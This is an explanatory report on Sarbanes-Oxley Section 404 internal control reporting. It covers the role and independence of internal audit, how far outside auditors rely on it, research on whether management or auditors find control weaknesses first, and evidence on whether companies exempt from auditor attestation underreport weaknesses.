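Neither part of Section 404 requires internal audit, but the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires it of every company listed there. *IPOs* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, quotes the exchange as saying that internal audit is meant to give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and controls. The company can hire an outside firm to do this, other than the one that audits its accounts. Nasdaq, the other main US exchange, does not require internal audit.

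### The Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, divides responsibility for risk and controls in its Three Lines Model. The first line is the managers and staff who run the business and operate its controls. The second is specialists, such as compliance officers, who advise and monitor the first line but still belong to management. Internal audit, the third line, answers to the board. The outside auditor is not one of the lines because it does not belong to the company.

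Suppose the oven maker has all of these. The controller compares each sale with the signed acceptance form, a compliance officer reviews a monthly list of missing forms, and an internal auditor tests whether both checks are done. If the chief financial officer tells the accounting department to use shipping papers instead of the forms, the compliance officer, who also works for the chief financial officer, may find it hard to object, but the internal auditor can go to the audit committee.

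The Three Lines Model is guidance, and companies have a lot of freedom in how they apply it. When the IIA circulated a draft update in early 2026, the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an association of corporate secretaries and lawyers, commented on it. Morrison (2026) reports in *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model* that the Society wanted the model to stay adaptable and avoid anything companies might read as prescriptive.

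In practice, internal auditors also do some of management's work. Rittenberg and Miller (2005) surveyed 171 senior internal auditors in late 2004 for *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Work*, and most of the heads of internal audit expected to play a major role in Section 404 monitoring and testing. They seem to have been right, as the IIA (2026), in a letter to the PCAOB, cites a 2025 KPMG study in which most respondents spent over 60% of their internal audit hours on Sarbanes-Oxley compliance.

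Management can use internal auditors' tests as evidence for its own report, which makes the report more reliable than one based only on asking staff. But internal auditors who did those tests are no longer well placed to check management's assessment independently.

### Who pays, who can dismiss and who finds out

The company pays for its own assessment, internal audit and attestation, so none is financially independent of it. They differ more in who can remove the people doing the checking and in what investors learn.

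| | Management's self-assessment | Internal audit | Auditor attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Managers and their staff | Employees outside the areas they test, or a hired firm | The accounting firm that audits the accounts |
| Who pays | The company | The company, often from a budget that management helps to set | The company, with the audit committee setting the fee |
| Who can dismiss them | Senior managers, or the board for the top executives | The board under the IIA's standards, but sometimes the chief executive in practice | The audit committee |
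| Who sees the detailed findings | Management, with serious problems going to the audit committee and the auditor | Management and the audit committee, and the outside auditor on request | Management and the audit committee |
| What investors see | A conclusion and any material weaknesses | Nothing | An opinion and any material weaknesses |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The SEC considered giving the committee the same duties for internal auditors but dropped the idea because most commenters did not support it. Ege (2013) recounts this history in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, a doctoral thesis that became a journal article in 2015. Bank regulators, however, do require the audit committee to oversee internal audit. Ege also quotes an audit committee member at a Nasdaq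 company, who said the company's director of internal audit "technically" reported to the committee's chair, but "in reality, he reports to the CEO."

A company that dismisses its outside auditor must announce it and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting. No equivalent rule covers the head of internal audit, so managers can remove one much more quietly. They can also leave the person in place and cut the budget or assign the staff to other projects. A 2026 report that the IIA publicized found that companies increasingly ask internal auditors to do more with limited budgets and staff. According to the IIA's *New Report Reveals the Value of Strategy Plus Increasing Responsibility* (2025), internal audit functions more closely aligned with company strategy were more likely to have sufficient funding. Those functions may be more useful, but an internal auditor might also conclude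 that work senior managers like is easier to get funded.

Internal auditors can also face outright pressure to suppress or alter their findings. Narayanaswamy, Raghunandan and Rama (2018) surveyed heads of internal audit in India and China and found that those with less support for their work faced more of this pressure. Khelil, Hussainey and Noubbigh (2016) studied what helps internal auditors stand up to management, using questionnaires sent to 60 listed Tunisian companies and 22 interviews. Heads of internal audit who could meet the audit committee privately showed more "moral courage". Whether the committee had a say in hiring and dismissing them made no significant difference, but with so few companies the study could easily have missed an effect.

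### When an outside auditor can rely on internal auditors

An outside auditor can save time by using internal auditors' work, but only after assessing their competence and objectivity under the PCAOB's *AS 2605*. The standard was written for audits of the accounts, but the PCAOB also applies the same two criteria in audits of controls.

To assess internal auditors' competence, the outside auditor considers their education, experience and professional certification, how well the company supervises them, and the quality of their written work. Their objectivity depends largely on their position in the company. The outside auditor asks how senior the head of internal audit is, whether that person has direct access to the audit committee, and whether the board oversees decisions to hire or dismiss them. The company should also keep internal auditors from auditing areas where they recently worked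 or where a relative holds an important job.

Internal auditors need to be both competent and objective. An expert who reports to the chief financial officer may know what is wrong with the oven maker's revenue but be afraid to write it down, while a beginner who is protected from that pressure may not notice the problem.

Even if the internal auditors pass, the outside auditor must check some of their work, for example by re-examining a few of the sales they tested and comparing the results. The internal auditors' work might be almost enough by itself for the oven maker's insurance policy, but not for its December revenue, where the risk is higher. Because the outside auditor alone is responsible for the opinion, it must also make the important judgments itself, including how large an error would be material, whether enough testing has been done and how serious a deficiency is.

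The IIA accepts this limit and writes that "reliance is not delegation". It complains that AS 2605 has barely changed since 2003, while the internal audit profession replaced its own standards in 2024 and the equivalent international auditing standard was last revised in 2013. It wants outside auditors to judge internal auditors by whether they follow the IIA's standards, and wants the PCAOB to name the IIA's certificate as a sign of competence. Clearer criteria might well reduce duplicate testing. But the IIA would also benefit if its certificate became more valuable, and a chief executive may still interfere with internal auditors who follow a professional standard.

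### Whether better internal audit means fewer weaknesses

Good internal auditors could reduce the number of material weaknesses a company reports, by getting problems fixed before year-end, or increase it, by finding problems that others would miss. *The Role of the Internal Audit Function in the Disclosure of Material Weaknesses* (Lin, Pizzini and colleagues, 2011) found signs of both effects in data from 214 companies.

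Companies disclosed fewer material weaknesses if their internal auditors were better educated, built quality checks into their fieldwork, audited activities related to financial reporting, and checked whether managers had fixed earlier problems. They disclosed more if their internal auditors graded the areas they audited and coordinated with the outside auditor. Lin and colleagues think the first group of results reflects prevention, partly because of the timing of the Section 404 work, and the second reflects better detection.

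These are correlations, so other explanations are possible. For example, serious control problems might lead a company to coordinate more with its outside auditor. A low number of disclosed weaknesses is also hard to interpret on its own, since the company could have fixed its weaknesses or failed to find them.

Ege avoided this difficulty by studying executive misconduct instead of disclosed weaknesses. The thesis covers 1,398 yearly observations of 617 companies from 2000 to 2009. Ege scored each company's internal audit using confidential IIA survey data on staff experience, certification, training, size, the reporting relationship with the audit committee, and whether the company used internal audit to train future managers. Ege defined misconduct as a credible allegation that executives had intentionally broken the law, for example through fraud or bribery, and took these allegations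 from government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits.

Companies with better internal audit had less misconduct, even after Ege controlled for the quality of their boards, audit committees and outside auditors. In Ege's summary of the thesis, a company one standard deviation above average in internal audit quality was about 2.3 percentage points less likely to have misconduct, against an overall rate of 9.9%. The thesis itself gives a reduction of 0.5 points from a base rate of 1.6%, for a company that is average in every other respect. The relative reductions are fairly similar, at about 24% and 30%.

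Companies with honest executives may be the ones that pay for good internal auditors, which would produce the same pattern even if the auditors deterred no misconduct. Ege tried to address this by looking at what companies did after their misconduct came out. Compared with similar companies, they had less competent internal auditors during the misconduct and hired more experienced and certified ones afterwards. This suggests that boards thought competence mattered, or at least wanted to look as if they did, but it is weaker evidence that competence would have prevented the misconduct.

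### Competence and independence

In Ege's study, internal auditors' competence was associated with less misconduct, but their objectivity was not. This is surprising if the main danger is that managers control the people checking them. One explanation is that a survey can record the official reporting line but not who has power over the internal auditor. If the director who "technically" reported to the audit committee had filled in the survey, the company's internal audit might have looked more objective than it was.

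Other studies disagree about how much independence matters. Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, emphasize that independence and competence matter together. A UK study, *Internal audit quality and earnings management*, recommends that companies concentrate on competence to stop managers from manipulating profits. A study in Malaysia, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, initially found, contrary to expectation, that companies with better internal audit had more abnormal accruals. These are accounting adjustments that normal business does not explain, and researchers treat them as a sign of unreliable accounts.

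*Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) found in an experiment that internal auditors were less likely to call a deficiency a material weakness if it concerned the "tone at the top", meaning the example set by senior managers, than if it concerned a single process. A bad example from senior managers can affect every process in the company, so one might expect internal auditors to grade it at least as severely. At the oven maker, they might readily report the missing forms but hesitate to say that the real weakness was the chief financial officer who asked for the shortcut.

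### Whether internal audit could replace attestation

Internal auditors sometimes find what outside auditors miss. In 2002, WorldCom's internal auditors discovered that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as assets, which its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had not caught. The discovery depended on the head of internal audit, who refused the chief financial officer's request to postpone the work and went to the audit committee. Attestation of controls did not exist yet, so the case shows only that internal audit can do better than an audit of the accounts.

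Ege found that good internal audit was associated with less misconduct among companies that also had outside auditors, after controlling for the quality of those auditors. Lin and colleagues found more disclosure where internal and outside auditors coordinated. Both results suggest that internal audit adds something to an outside audit. Neither study tested companies that had internal audit but no attestation, so they do not show that companies could drop attestation.

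Replacing attestation would also make it harder for internal auditors' findings to reach investors. In an audit of controls, the outside auditor must read the internal auditors' reports on financial controls and evaluate any deficiencies they identify. If the oven maker's internal auditor reports the missing forms in November and management decides they are unimportant, the outside auditor can disagree and report a material weakness. Without attestation, what investors learn would depend on management's own assessment.

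Most exempt companies are also too small for us to learn much about them from the evidence. Only four of the 171 respondents to Rittenberg and Miller's survey worked at companies with sales below $200 million. A company with three people in its accounting department is unlikely to have a separate internal auditor, and if it does, that person may work close to everyone they are supposed to test.

In March, Slack-Jorgensen (2026) reported in *IIA Pushes to Modernize SOX with Greater Role for Internal Audit* that the IIA was asking for a larger role for internal audit. The NYSE moved in the other direction in July 2026, when it proposed giving newly public companies five years after listing to set up internal audit, instead of the one year they have had since 2013. It argued that companies need time to build a good internal audit function and that investors have other protections in the meantime,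 including management's assessment and, at some companies, attestation. The exchange described internal audit as a supplement to these protections.

CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline* examined more than 100 comment letters and found that most opposed or questioned the plan. Many came from internal auditors, whose jobs depend partly on such rules. Cohn (2026), in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, reported that the IIA asked the SEC to reject the plan. Stavely (2026), in *NYSE Wants to Give New Public Companies Five Years*, objects that the exchange gave no figures for how many companies the change would affect or what the current rule costs them. Stavely's firm also has an interest, because it advises companies on setting up internal audit.

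Stavely also points out that most newly public companies are already exempt from attestation, so the NYSE's argument is weakest for the companies its proposal would help most. Many of them could go five years with neither internal audit nor attestation, and the SEC has proposed extending the five-year exemption to newly public companies of any size.

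## Who finds control weaknesses first

If a company has no auditor attestation, its investors depend on what management can find without help. It is hard to judge from audited companies' published reports how much management would find alone, because management and the auditor almost always agree by the time they publish. A company that discloses a material weakness describes the problem but usually doesn't say who found it.

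Some filings contain a clue about who found the problem. Scarborough and Taylor, an SEC accountant and an accounting professor, counted the problems that companies with ineffective controls cited in the first two years of Section 404. In the first year, 297 of 598 companies (about half) cited large or numerous adjustments by the auditor or at year-end, as did 355 of 402 (88%) in the second. An adjustment is a correction to the draft accounts. If the auditor had to ask for it, the company's own controls had missed the error. But the category also covers year-end corrections that the company's accountants may have made themselves, so researchers need the audit firms' private records to determine who noticed the problem.

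### The audit firms' own records

Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham of Bentley University studied whether management or the auditor had detected control deficiencies, including those too minor to be material weaknesses (*Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, 2011). Their samples came from several audit firms and covered 2004 and 2005. The companies had revenue of $1 billion or less, and auditors were testing their controls under Section 404(b).

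*Statement of Joseph V. Carcello* (2012), testimony to a House subcommittee, cites a study in which auditors had detected about 75% of the deficiencies that the companies had not yet fixed. Bentley University's *Why We Need Independent Auditors* gives the figure as 72%. Carcello, an accounting professor who was urging Congress not to exempt more companies from auditor attestation, called the study "the most compelling evidence" for it.

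Auditors can discover a control problem by testing the control, or by finding an error in the accounts and tracing its cause. According to the Journal of Accountancy, SEC staff reviewed the research in 2011 and concluded that auditors had found more weaknesses by testing controls than by testing the figures directly. Carcello adds that auditors' control tests detected a significant percentage of the deficiencies in two areas that matter for fraud: revenue and the "control environment", which includes the example set by top managers. This matters for exempt companies, whose auditors may test few controls. If the oven maker were exempt, its auditor might still discover that three December sales belonged in January, but would be less likely to discover that the accounting department had stopped asking for acceptance forms.

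When managers found a deficiency themselves, they tended to grade it as less severe than the auditor did, and auditors frequently overrode their grade. The auditor's grade wasn't necessarily right, since the meaning of "material weakness" was still unsettled in 2004 and an auditor who feared being blamed later had a reason to grade severely. But an exempt company has no attesting auditor to override management's grade, so even the deficiencies that managers find may not reach investors.

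The 75% includes deficiencies less serious than material weaknesses, so it is not the share of material weaknesses that only an auditor would find. Bentley University notes that many of the companies with clean opinions on their controls had numerous deficiencies. Their auditors can't have considered any of these material weaknesses, and auditors may have found a larger or smaller share of the serious problems than of the minor ones. The percentage also leaves out deficiencies that nobody found. *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk* (Calvin, 2017) argues that auditors discover some material weaknesses a year or more late, so there may be many undiscovered deficiencies.

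Credit for a discovery can also be hard to assign. The SEC staff's summary groups weaknesses that the auditor found alone with those that the auditor and the company found jointly. If the 75% also includes joint discoveries, managers helped find some of those weaknesses. The auditor may also be first only because of scheduling. Suppose the oven maker's auditor inspects the December acceptance forms on January 8 and finds four missing, and the payroll accountant was going to inspect them on January 15. The auditor gets the credit, although the company would have found the same problem a week later.

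### Silence in the quarterly filings

Other researchers have used public filings to look for companies that reported no problem until an auditor examined their controls. Top officers had been certifying their companies' quarterly and annual reports under Section 302 since August 2002, more than two years before the first Section 404 reports. If the officers knew about a material weakness, investors might expect them to have disclosed it in one of those filings.

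Governance Intelligence's *Control issues* (2006) describes a study by the consultancy Lord & Benoit of 586 companies that reported ineffective controls in the first year of Section 404. Only 75 of them (13%) had reported ineffective controls under Section 302 in the quarter before, and only 47 (8%) had done so the previous year. Lord & Benoit suggested that the independent audit may have led companies to disclose weaknesses they would not have disclosed voluntarily.

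Hermanson and Ye (2009), in *Why Do Some Accelerated Filers with SOX Section 404 Material Weaknesses Provide*, studied 451 accelerated filers with adverse reports in that first year and found that 27% had warned investors of at least one of the deficiencies earlier in the fiscal year. This is about twice Lord & Benoit's figure for the last quarter, probably because Hermanson and Ye counted warnings made at any time in the year, even if the officers had not called the controls ineffective.

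Some companies may have had innocent reasons for not reporting weaknesses earlier. A consultant told Governance Intelligence that a new financial system can prompt a company to retest its controls and uncover problems that did not exist before. But David Richards, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, thought it very unlikely that so many problems had suddenly appeared in the last quarter. The types of weakness support his view, since many involved poor documentation or too few competent accountants, and these problems usually take a long time to develop.

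Officers may also have known about a weakness and said nothing. Hermanson and Ye found that warnings were less common at companies that later sold shares to raise money, and at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board. They were more common where the weaknesses were more severe, the audit committee met more often, or the auditor was more independent and put in more effort. If some officers were keeping quiet, they had found those weaknesses before the auditor, who was the first to make sure that investors heard about them.

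A bigger difficulty is that these companies began getting auditors' opinions on their controls in the same year that management began yearly assessments under Section 404(a). They had neither before November 2004. The auditors may have found the new weaknesses through their tests, or managers may have found them by looking properly for the first time.

Management's assessment can be studied separately from auditor attestation at the smallest companies, because their managers began yearly assessments in fiscal 2007 and their auditors never had to attest. *Early Warnings of Internal Control Problems* (Munsif, Raghunandan and Rama, 2013) repeated the earlier study for 2007 and 2008 and included these companies. *Occurrence and Consequences of Surprise Internal Control Disclosures* (Belina, 2018), a doctoral thesis, extended the comparison to 2016 and also gives the figures from the two earlier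 studies.

| Study | Years | Auditor attests? | Companies with adverse yearly reports | Share that had warned investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermanson and Ye | First year of Section 404 | Yes | 451 | 27% |
| Munsif and colleagues | 2007 | Yes | 198 | 43% |
| Munsif and colleagues | 2008 | Yes | 105 | 41% |
| Munsif and colleagues | 2007 | No | 305 | 20% |
| Munsif and colleagues | 2008 | No | 296 | 56% |
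| Belina | 2004–2016 | Yes | 1,146 | 22% |
| Belina | 2007–2016 | No | 744 | 23% |

In 2007, 80% of the small companies that reported ineffective controls had given no warning in earlier quarters, even though none of them had auditor attestation. Over Belina's much longer period, the proportion without a warning is almost the same for companies with attestation (78%) and without it (77%). So when a weakness first appears in the annual report, that is poor evidence that an attesting auditor found it.

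One reason may be that managers examine controls more closely for the annual assessment than they do each quarter. Another is that exempt companies still have their accounts audited, usually around when management finishes its assessment. Belina found that among exempt companies, large or numerous adjustments by the auditor or at year-end were more common when the weakness came as a surprise. In some of these cases, the auditor probably found an error in the figures, and management then had to admit that its controls had missed it.

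Both percentages are based only on companies that reported a weakness. If an exempt company has a weakness that only a control audit would have revealed, it reports effective controls and is not counted. The similar percentages therefore do not mean that managers of exempt companies find as much as managers and auditors find together.

### What managers might find alone

Both kinds of evidence mostly cover problems still open at year-end, which makes managers look worse at finding problems than they are. Suppose a company has 100 control deficiencies. Management finds 60 during the year and fixes 48 of them, leaving 12. The auditor then finds 36 of the 40 that management missed, too late to fix them by year-end. The auditor found 75% of the known deficiencies still open (36 of 48), even though management found 62.5% of all those discovered (60 of 96).

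At another company, management finds only 12 of the 100 deficiencies and fixes none, and the auditor again finds 36. The auditor's share is still 75%, even though management found only a fifth as many deficiencies as at the first company. Bedard and Graham's percentage can therefore be the same whether management finds most problems early or hardly looks.

In Belina's data, companies often fixed disclosed weaknesses before year-end. In 325 cases, a company with attestation disclosed a material weakness in a quarterly filing and then reported effective controls at year-end. In another 253 cases, the company disclosed a weakness early but still had ineffective controls at year-end. For companies without attestation, the numbers are 139 and 169. Including companies that had effective controls again by year-end raises the proportion that disclosed a weakness before the yearly report from 22%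 to 39% with attestation, and from 23% to 35% without it. These figures leave out weaknesses that managers found and fixed without telling investors.

Managers were also new to the work in 2004, and the SEC did not issue guidance for them until 2007. Scarborough and Taylor report that the proportion of companies with ineffective controls fell from 15.7% in the first year to 10.3% in the second. Of the 402 companies with ineffective controls in the second year, 154 had also reported them in the first. Many companies had evidently fixed their problems. But because auditors tested the controls in both years, the fall does not show that managers had become better at finding weaknesses on their own.

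The small companies seem to have improved faster, as the proportion that had warned investors rose from 20% in 2007 to 56% in 2008. Some of that rise may only reflect old weaknesses. A company that reported a weakness at the end of 2007 and had not fixed it would probably mention it again in its 2008 quarterly filings, which would count as an early warning for that year.

Belina avoids this problem by leaving out companies that had reported ineffective controls in either of the previous two years. Surprises were still the norm, and Belina concludes that inexperience cannot explain them. This is persuasive evidence that surprises were not only a problem of the first year or two. But the exclusion also removes the companies with the most recent practice at handling a material weakness, so the sample is poorly suited to studying whether companies learn. It also makes early warnings rarer than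 they would be among all companies, so Belina's percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2007 and 2008.

The hardest thing to know is how managers would behave if no auditor tested their controls. Managers who expect an auditor to test a control may test it less thoroughly themselves, since the company is already paying for the auditor's test. The oven maker's management might ask only the controller about the acceptance forms because it knows the auditor will inspect them in January. If the company became exempt from attestation, management might start inspecting the forms itself, and would then find some of the weaknesses the auditor used to find.

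Bedard and Graham, by contrast, expected managers to find even fewer weaknesses without an audit than they did in 2004 and 2005. In a passage that Carcello quotes, they stress that managers found so few even though they were "aware that auditors will soon follow with their own tests," a prospect that may have made them more careful.

The quarterly filings offer a rough test. If managers with attestation were leaving much of the searching to their auditors, they should give early warnings less often than managers at exempt companies, who have no attesting auditor to rely on. In Belina's data the rates are almost identical, at 22% and 23%, which suggests that relying on the auditor does not have a large effect. But exempt companies are smaller and have fewer accountants, so their managers could be trying harder and still finding problems no earlier.

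Auditors may influence what officers disclose under Section 302, even though it requires no attestation. The SEC staff's review found that officers were more likely to disclose material weaknesses in the fourth quarter, when auditors were most often in the client's office. This timing is weak evidence on its own, because managers also do much of their own yearly testing around then. But disclosure was also more likely when the audit firm or local office had experience with Section 404 audits, which managers' schedules would not explain.

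If there had been no control audits in Bedard and Graham's sample, managers might have found anything from less than a quarter of the open deficiencies to well over half, depending on how many they were leaving for the auditor and how many they would have reached later. The study supports the weaker claim that auditors testing controls found many problems that managers had not yet found.

None of the later research described here provides a newer count of the same kind. Aobdia and colleagues also used private data, including the less serious deficiencies that companies do not publish, but they studied why auditors miss material weaknesses. Their summary does not cover who found the known ones first. The SEC's comparison for 2021 to 2024 is more recent but includes only the published conclusions.

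Bedard and Graham's data are more than 20 years old, and auditors and managers have both changed how they work since then. The 2007 audit standard let auditors concentrate on fewer controls, which would tend to lower their share of discoveries. The SEC's guidance that year may have lowered it further by directing managers to the riskiest accounts, but the guidance also let managers test less, which would leave more for auditors to find.

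## Whether exempt companies report fewer weaknesses than they have

Exempt companies report ineffective controls much more often than audited companies do. According to the SEC's May 2026 proposal, an average of 41.8% of non-accelerated filers, which are exempt, reported ineffective controls in management reports for fiscal years 2021 to 2024, compared with 15.7% of accelerated filers and 5.2% of large accelerated filers. If managers claimed that controls were effective whenever no auditor checked, exempt companies would report ineffective controls less often than audited ones.

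Exempt companies could still have more weaknesses than they report. To test this, researchers have to use evidence other than the companies' own reports to estimate how many had ineffective controls.

### Reported weaknesses per restatement

Restatements are a sign of failed controls, so they offer a rough estimate of actual weaknesses. The SEC also counted the companies that later restated their accounts for fiscal years 2021 to 2023 to correct a material error. Among emerging growth companies, which it counted separately, 14.7% restated. The second row of the table excludes these companies.

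| | Non-accelerated filers | Accelerated filers | Large accelerated filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported ineffective controls, 2021–2024 | 41.8% | 15.7% | 5.2% |
| Restated for a material error, 2021–2023 | 5.4% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Reports of ineffective controls per restatement | 7.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Exempt companies have more than twice as many reports of ineffective controls for each restatement as the other two groups. If they kept quiet about most of their weaknesses, that number should be low.

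The two rows of percentages cover different years and companies. Only the first includes 2024, but dropping that year hardly changes the ratios. The first row also includes emerging growth companies, which the second leaves out, and this difference matters more. In 2021, 31.4% of emerging growth companies restated, probably because of special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money from the public to buy a private business. That April, SEC staff published a statement on how SPACs should account for warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, and many SPACs had to correct their accounts. The rate for emerging growth companies was 9.6% and 7.9% in the next two years. If we leave out 2021 and put these companies back into the second row, assuming they made up the same share of each group as in 2024, the ratio for exempt companies falls to about 6.0.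 The gap is then smaller but still large, since the ratio is about 3.1 for accelerated filers and 3.9 for large accelerated filers.

The SEC suggests that exempt companies restate less than one might expect because many have little or no revenue. A company still developing its first drug, for example, has no sales to record in the wrong year. In its 2020 rule on filer status, the SEC attributed 10% to 20% of restatements to errors in recognizing revenue. It also found that companies with revenue below $100 million had restatement rates three to nine percentage points lower than other companies of the same filer status. But that comparison includes small corrections. For material restatements from 2014 to 2016, the rate among non-accelerated filers was 3.2% for low-revenue companies and 3.8% for the others. Low revenue therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap.

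Repeated reports are a more serious problem for the ratio. About a quarter of non-accelerated filers (24.9%) reported ineffective controls in all four years to 2024, compared with 4.2% of accelerated filers and 0.4% of large accelerated filers. Suppose the oven maker has two accounting staff and cannot afford a third. It may report every year that it has too few staff to separate conflicting duties, yet never publish a wrong figure. The SEC's percentages would count that one weakness four times over the four years.

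Exempt companies that report ineffective controls often seem to lack trained accounting staff. According to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022), 71.5% of the management reports that found controls ineffective in fiscal 2021 cited this problem, against 48.7% of adverse auditor opinions. Exempt companies also take longer to fix the weaknesses they report. The SEC cites a study by Munsif and Singhvi in which 77% of accelerated filers that disclosed a material weakness in 2008 reported none in 2009, compared with only about 30% of non-accelerated filers. The high ratio for exempt companies may therefore partly reflect how long their weaknesses last, which would make it weaker evidence of how readily they report new ones.

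The denominator is also flawed, because an error leads to a restatement only if somebody discovers it. Smaller companies get less attention from analysts, the press and large investors, so more of their errors may go unnoticed. That would also make these companies look more forthcoming than they are.

The ratio counts only reports from companies that admit to weaknesses, but the companies suspected of hiding one are among the 58% that report effective controls. A better test would count how many of that 58% later restate. SEC staff reviewed such evidence in 2011. As the SEC later summarized it, restatements after a report of effective controls were 46% higher among companies that filed only a management report. This suggests underreporting, but small companies may have more errors for other reasons, and audited companies also restate after their auditors have called their controls effective.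 The 46% difference is better evidence than the ratio, though it doesn't show how many companies had a weakness they should have reported.

### Predicting who should have reported a weakness

In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) tried to estimate that number by studying exempt companies from 2007 to 2014. The SEC describes their two-step method in its 2020 rule.

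Ge and colleagues used characteristics associated with ineffective controls to predict how many exempt companies had them, then compared the prediction with what the companies reported. Companies that disclose new weaknesses when they first need attestation tend to be younger, smaller and unprofitable, with more business segments and fewer institutional investors. Past restatements and late filings are also warning signs. Suppose that 20 exempt companies are all young, unprofitable and late with their filings. If the model predicts that 12 of them have ineffective controls and only 10 report them, then two are probably underreporting.

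Ge and colleagues next estimated how much of this underreporting an auditor would correct. They looked at how exempt companies' reports changed when the companies grew large enough to need attestation.

An estimated 9.3% of exempt companies wrongly reported effective controls. An audit of controls would have led 38.1% of these companies, or 3.5% of all exempt companies, to report correctly. The remaining 5.8% would still have reported effective controls.

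Summaries of the study differ on what the 9.3% is a percentage of. The SEC applies it to all non-accelerated filers, while the legal blog freewritings.law applies it only to exempt companies that reported effective controls. If the estimate still held today, about 42 of every 100 exempt companies would report ineffective controls. On the SEC's reading, another nine would have ineffective controls without reporting them, and audits would correct three or four of those. On the blog's reading, about five would, and audits would correct two. Either way, more than 80% of the exempt companies with ineffective controls would report them.

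The model makes errors in both directions. It would count a young company that loses money as likely to have a weakness, even if the company has an excellent controller. It is also based only on weaknesses that somebody found, so if managers and auditors both tend to overlook a certain kind of problem, the model will classify companies with that problem as sound.

The second step is also uncertain, because the companies that lose their exemption are usually growing. If the oven maker doubles its sales in a year, its accounting department may fall behind, and its first control audit could reveal a weakness that did not exist when management last reported. Audit Analytics found that 28.4% of first-time attestations in fiscal 2021 were adverse, compared with 5.8% of all attestations. Some of those companies may have wrongly reported effective controls the year before. Others had probably already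 been reporting the same weakness, or had only just developed one.

Companies may also fix their controls because they know an auditor is coming. In the same study, 62.5% of the companies that had reported weaknesses while exempt fixed them when they became accelerated filers. If some underreporting companies did the same, they would have had nothing left to report when the auditor arrived, and the 38.1% figure would be too low.

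The SEC used the 3.5% figure in its 2020 analysis. It thought the figure might be somewhat too high for companies with little revenue, whose accounting systems may be simpler, but did not adjust it. Commenters replied that a company's risk also depends on how competent its managers are and how many accountants it has.

### The cost of unreported weaknesses

Ge and colleagues also estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They compared this with two harms from unreported weaknesses: $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that failed to fix them, and a delayed fall of $935 million in market value.

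freewritings.law describes the sample as 5,302 exempt firms, and the SEC gives the study's estimate of the savings as $73,165 a year. Multiplying the two gives $388 million, so the 5,302 are probably yearly observations, with many companies appearing more than once.

To estimate the $719 million, Ge and colleagues looked at exempt companies that disclosed a weakness and then fixed it. Their performance improved relative to that of the suspected underreporters. Better controls could well have caused this. For example, a company with accurate inventory records is less likely to order parts it already has. But a company that fixes its controls may also have new managers or more cash, and might have improved anyway.

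The $935 million is harder to interpret as a cost. If investors learn about a weakness late, the share price stays too high in the meantime. Buyers overpay, but sellers gain the same amount. Part of the eventual fall in price presumably also reflects the poor performance already counted in the $719 million, so adding the two figures would count some of the harm twice.

Any comparison with the $388 million in saved fees also depends on how much of the harm an audit would prevent. If the $719 million covers all the suspected underreporters, and an audit would correct only 38.1% of them, then the exemption is responsible for about $274 million, which is less than the fees saved. If it covers only the companies an audit would correct, the exemption is responsible for the full $719 million, which is more than the fees saved. The dollar figures are therefore weaker evidence than the estimate that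 some companies underreport. Ge and colleagues also point out that shareholders of every exempt company benefit from lower fees, while only shareholders of the underreporting companies bear the costs.

### First reports with and without an auditor

Kinney and Shepardson (2011) compared what small companies reported when they first had to examine their controls. Their paper, *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, uses data from 2003 to 2008, covering the first control audits at some companies and the first management reports at others that never had a control audit.

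Disclosure of material weaknesses rose substantially, and by similar amounts, at companies with auditor attestation and at exempt companies. If auditors had been the main reason that companies disclosed weaknesses, the rise should have been much smaller at exempt companies. Audit fees more than doubled in the first year of attestation and stayed high, while those of exempt companies grew by about 10% a year. Kinney and Shepardson concluded that management reports and an ordinary audit of the accounts may be a cost-effective alternative to attestation for small companies.

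They also found that the ordinary audit may reveal many weaknesses by itself if someone traces the known accounting errors to their causes. This supports Belina's finding that exempt companies often disclosed surprise weaknesses alongside large corrections to their draft accounts.

The two groups could show similar increases in disclosure and still have reported different shares of their weaknesses. Companies without attestation were generally smaller, and smaller companies tend to have weaker controls. Suppose that 20% of companies with attestation and 40% of those without it have ineffective controls. If 15% of each group reports them, the companies with attestation have disclosed three-quarters of their cases and those without it fewer than half.

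The managers who published the first unaudited reports also had a reason to be careful that later managers lacked. Attestation was still due a year later, so a manager who called the controls effective in March 2008 could expect an auditor to examine them soon. The study is good evidence that managers can make many disclosures without an auditor's opinion, but it cannot show what they do once they know that no auditor will examine their controls.

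Fan, Li and Raghunandan (2017), in *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative*, examined the accounts, rather than the control reports, of companies with market values below $150 million. After management reports became mandatory for exempt companies, abnormal accounting adjustments and the likelihood of material misstatements both fell more at those companies than at small companies whose controls were audited. This suggests that managers did not treat the new assessment as a formality. But the audited companies had been reporting on their controls for about three years by then, so they may have already made the easiest improvements. The result is also better evidence on whether self-assessment is useful than on whether exempt companies report all their weaknesses.

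### Companies just above and below a threshold

The best way to remove the effect of size is to compare companies of nearly the same size with different obligations. McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited did this for 2004 to 2015 and summarized the results on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. At the time, a company generally needed attestation if its public float was at least $75 million. A company with a float of $74 million probably has much the same controls as one with $76 million, so any sharp difference is likely to come from attestation. They studied companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million and tested statistically for a jump at the threshold.

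Once exempt companies had to publish management reports, they were slightly more likely than audited ones to disclose control problems. The study found no evidence that their disclosures were less informative, as measured by how well they predicted later restatements. It also found no evidence that attestation made the accounts more reliable.

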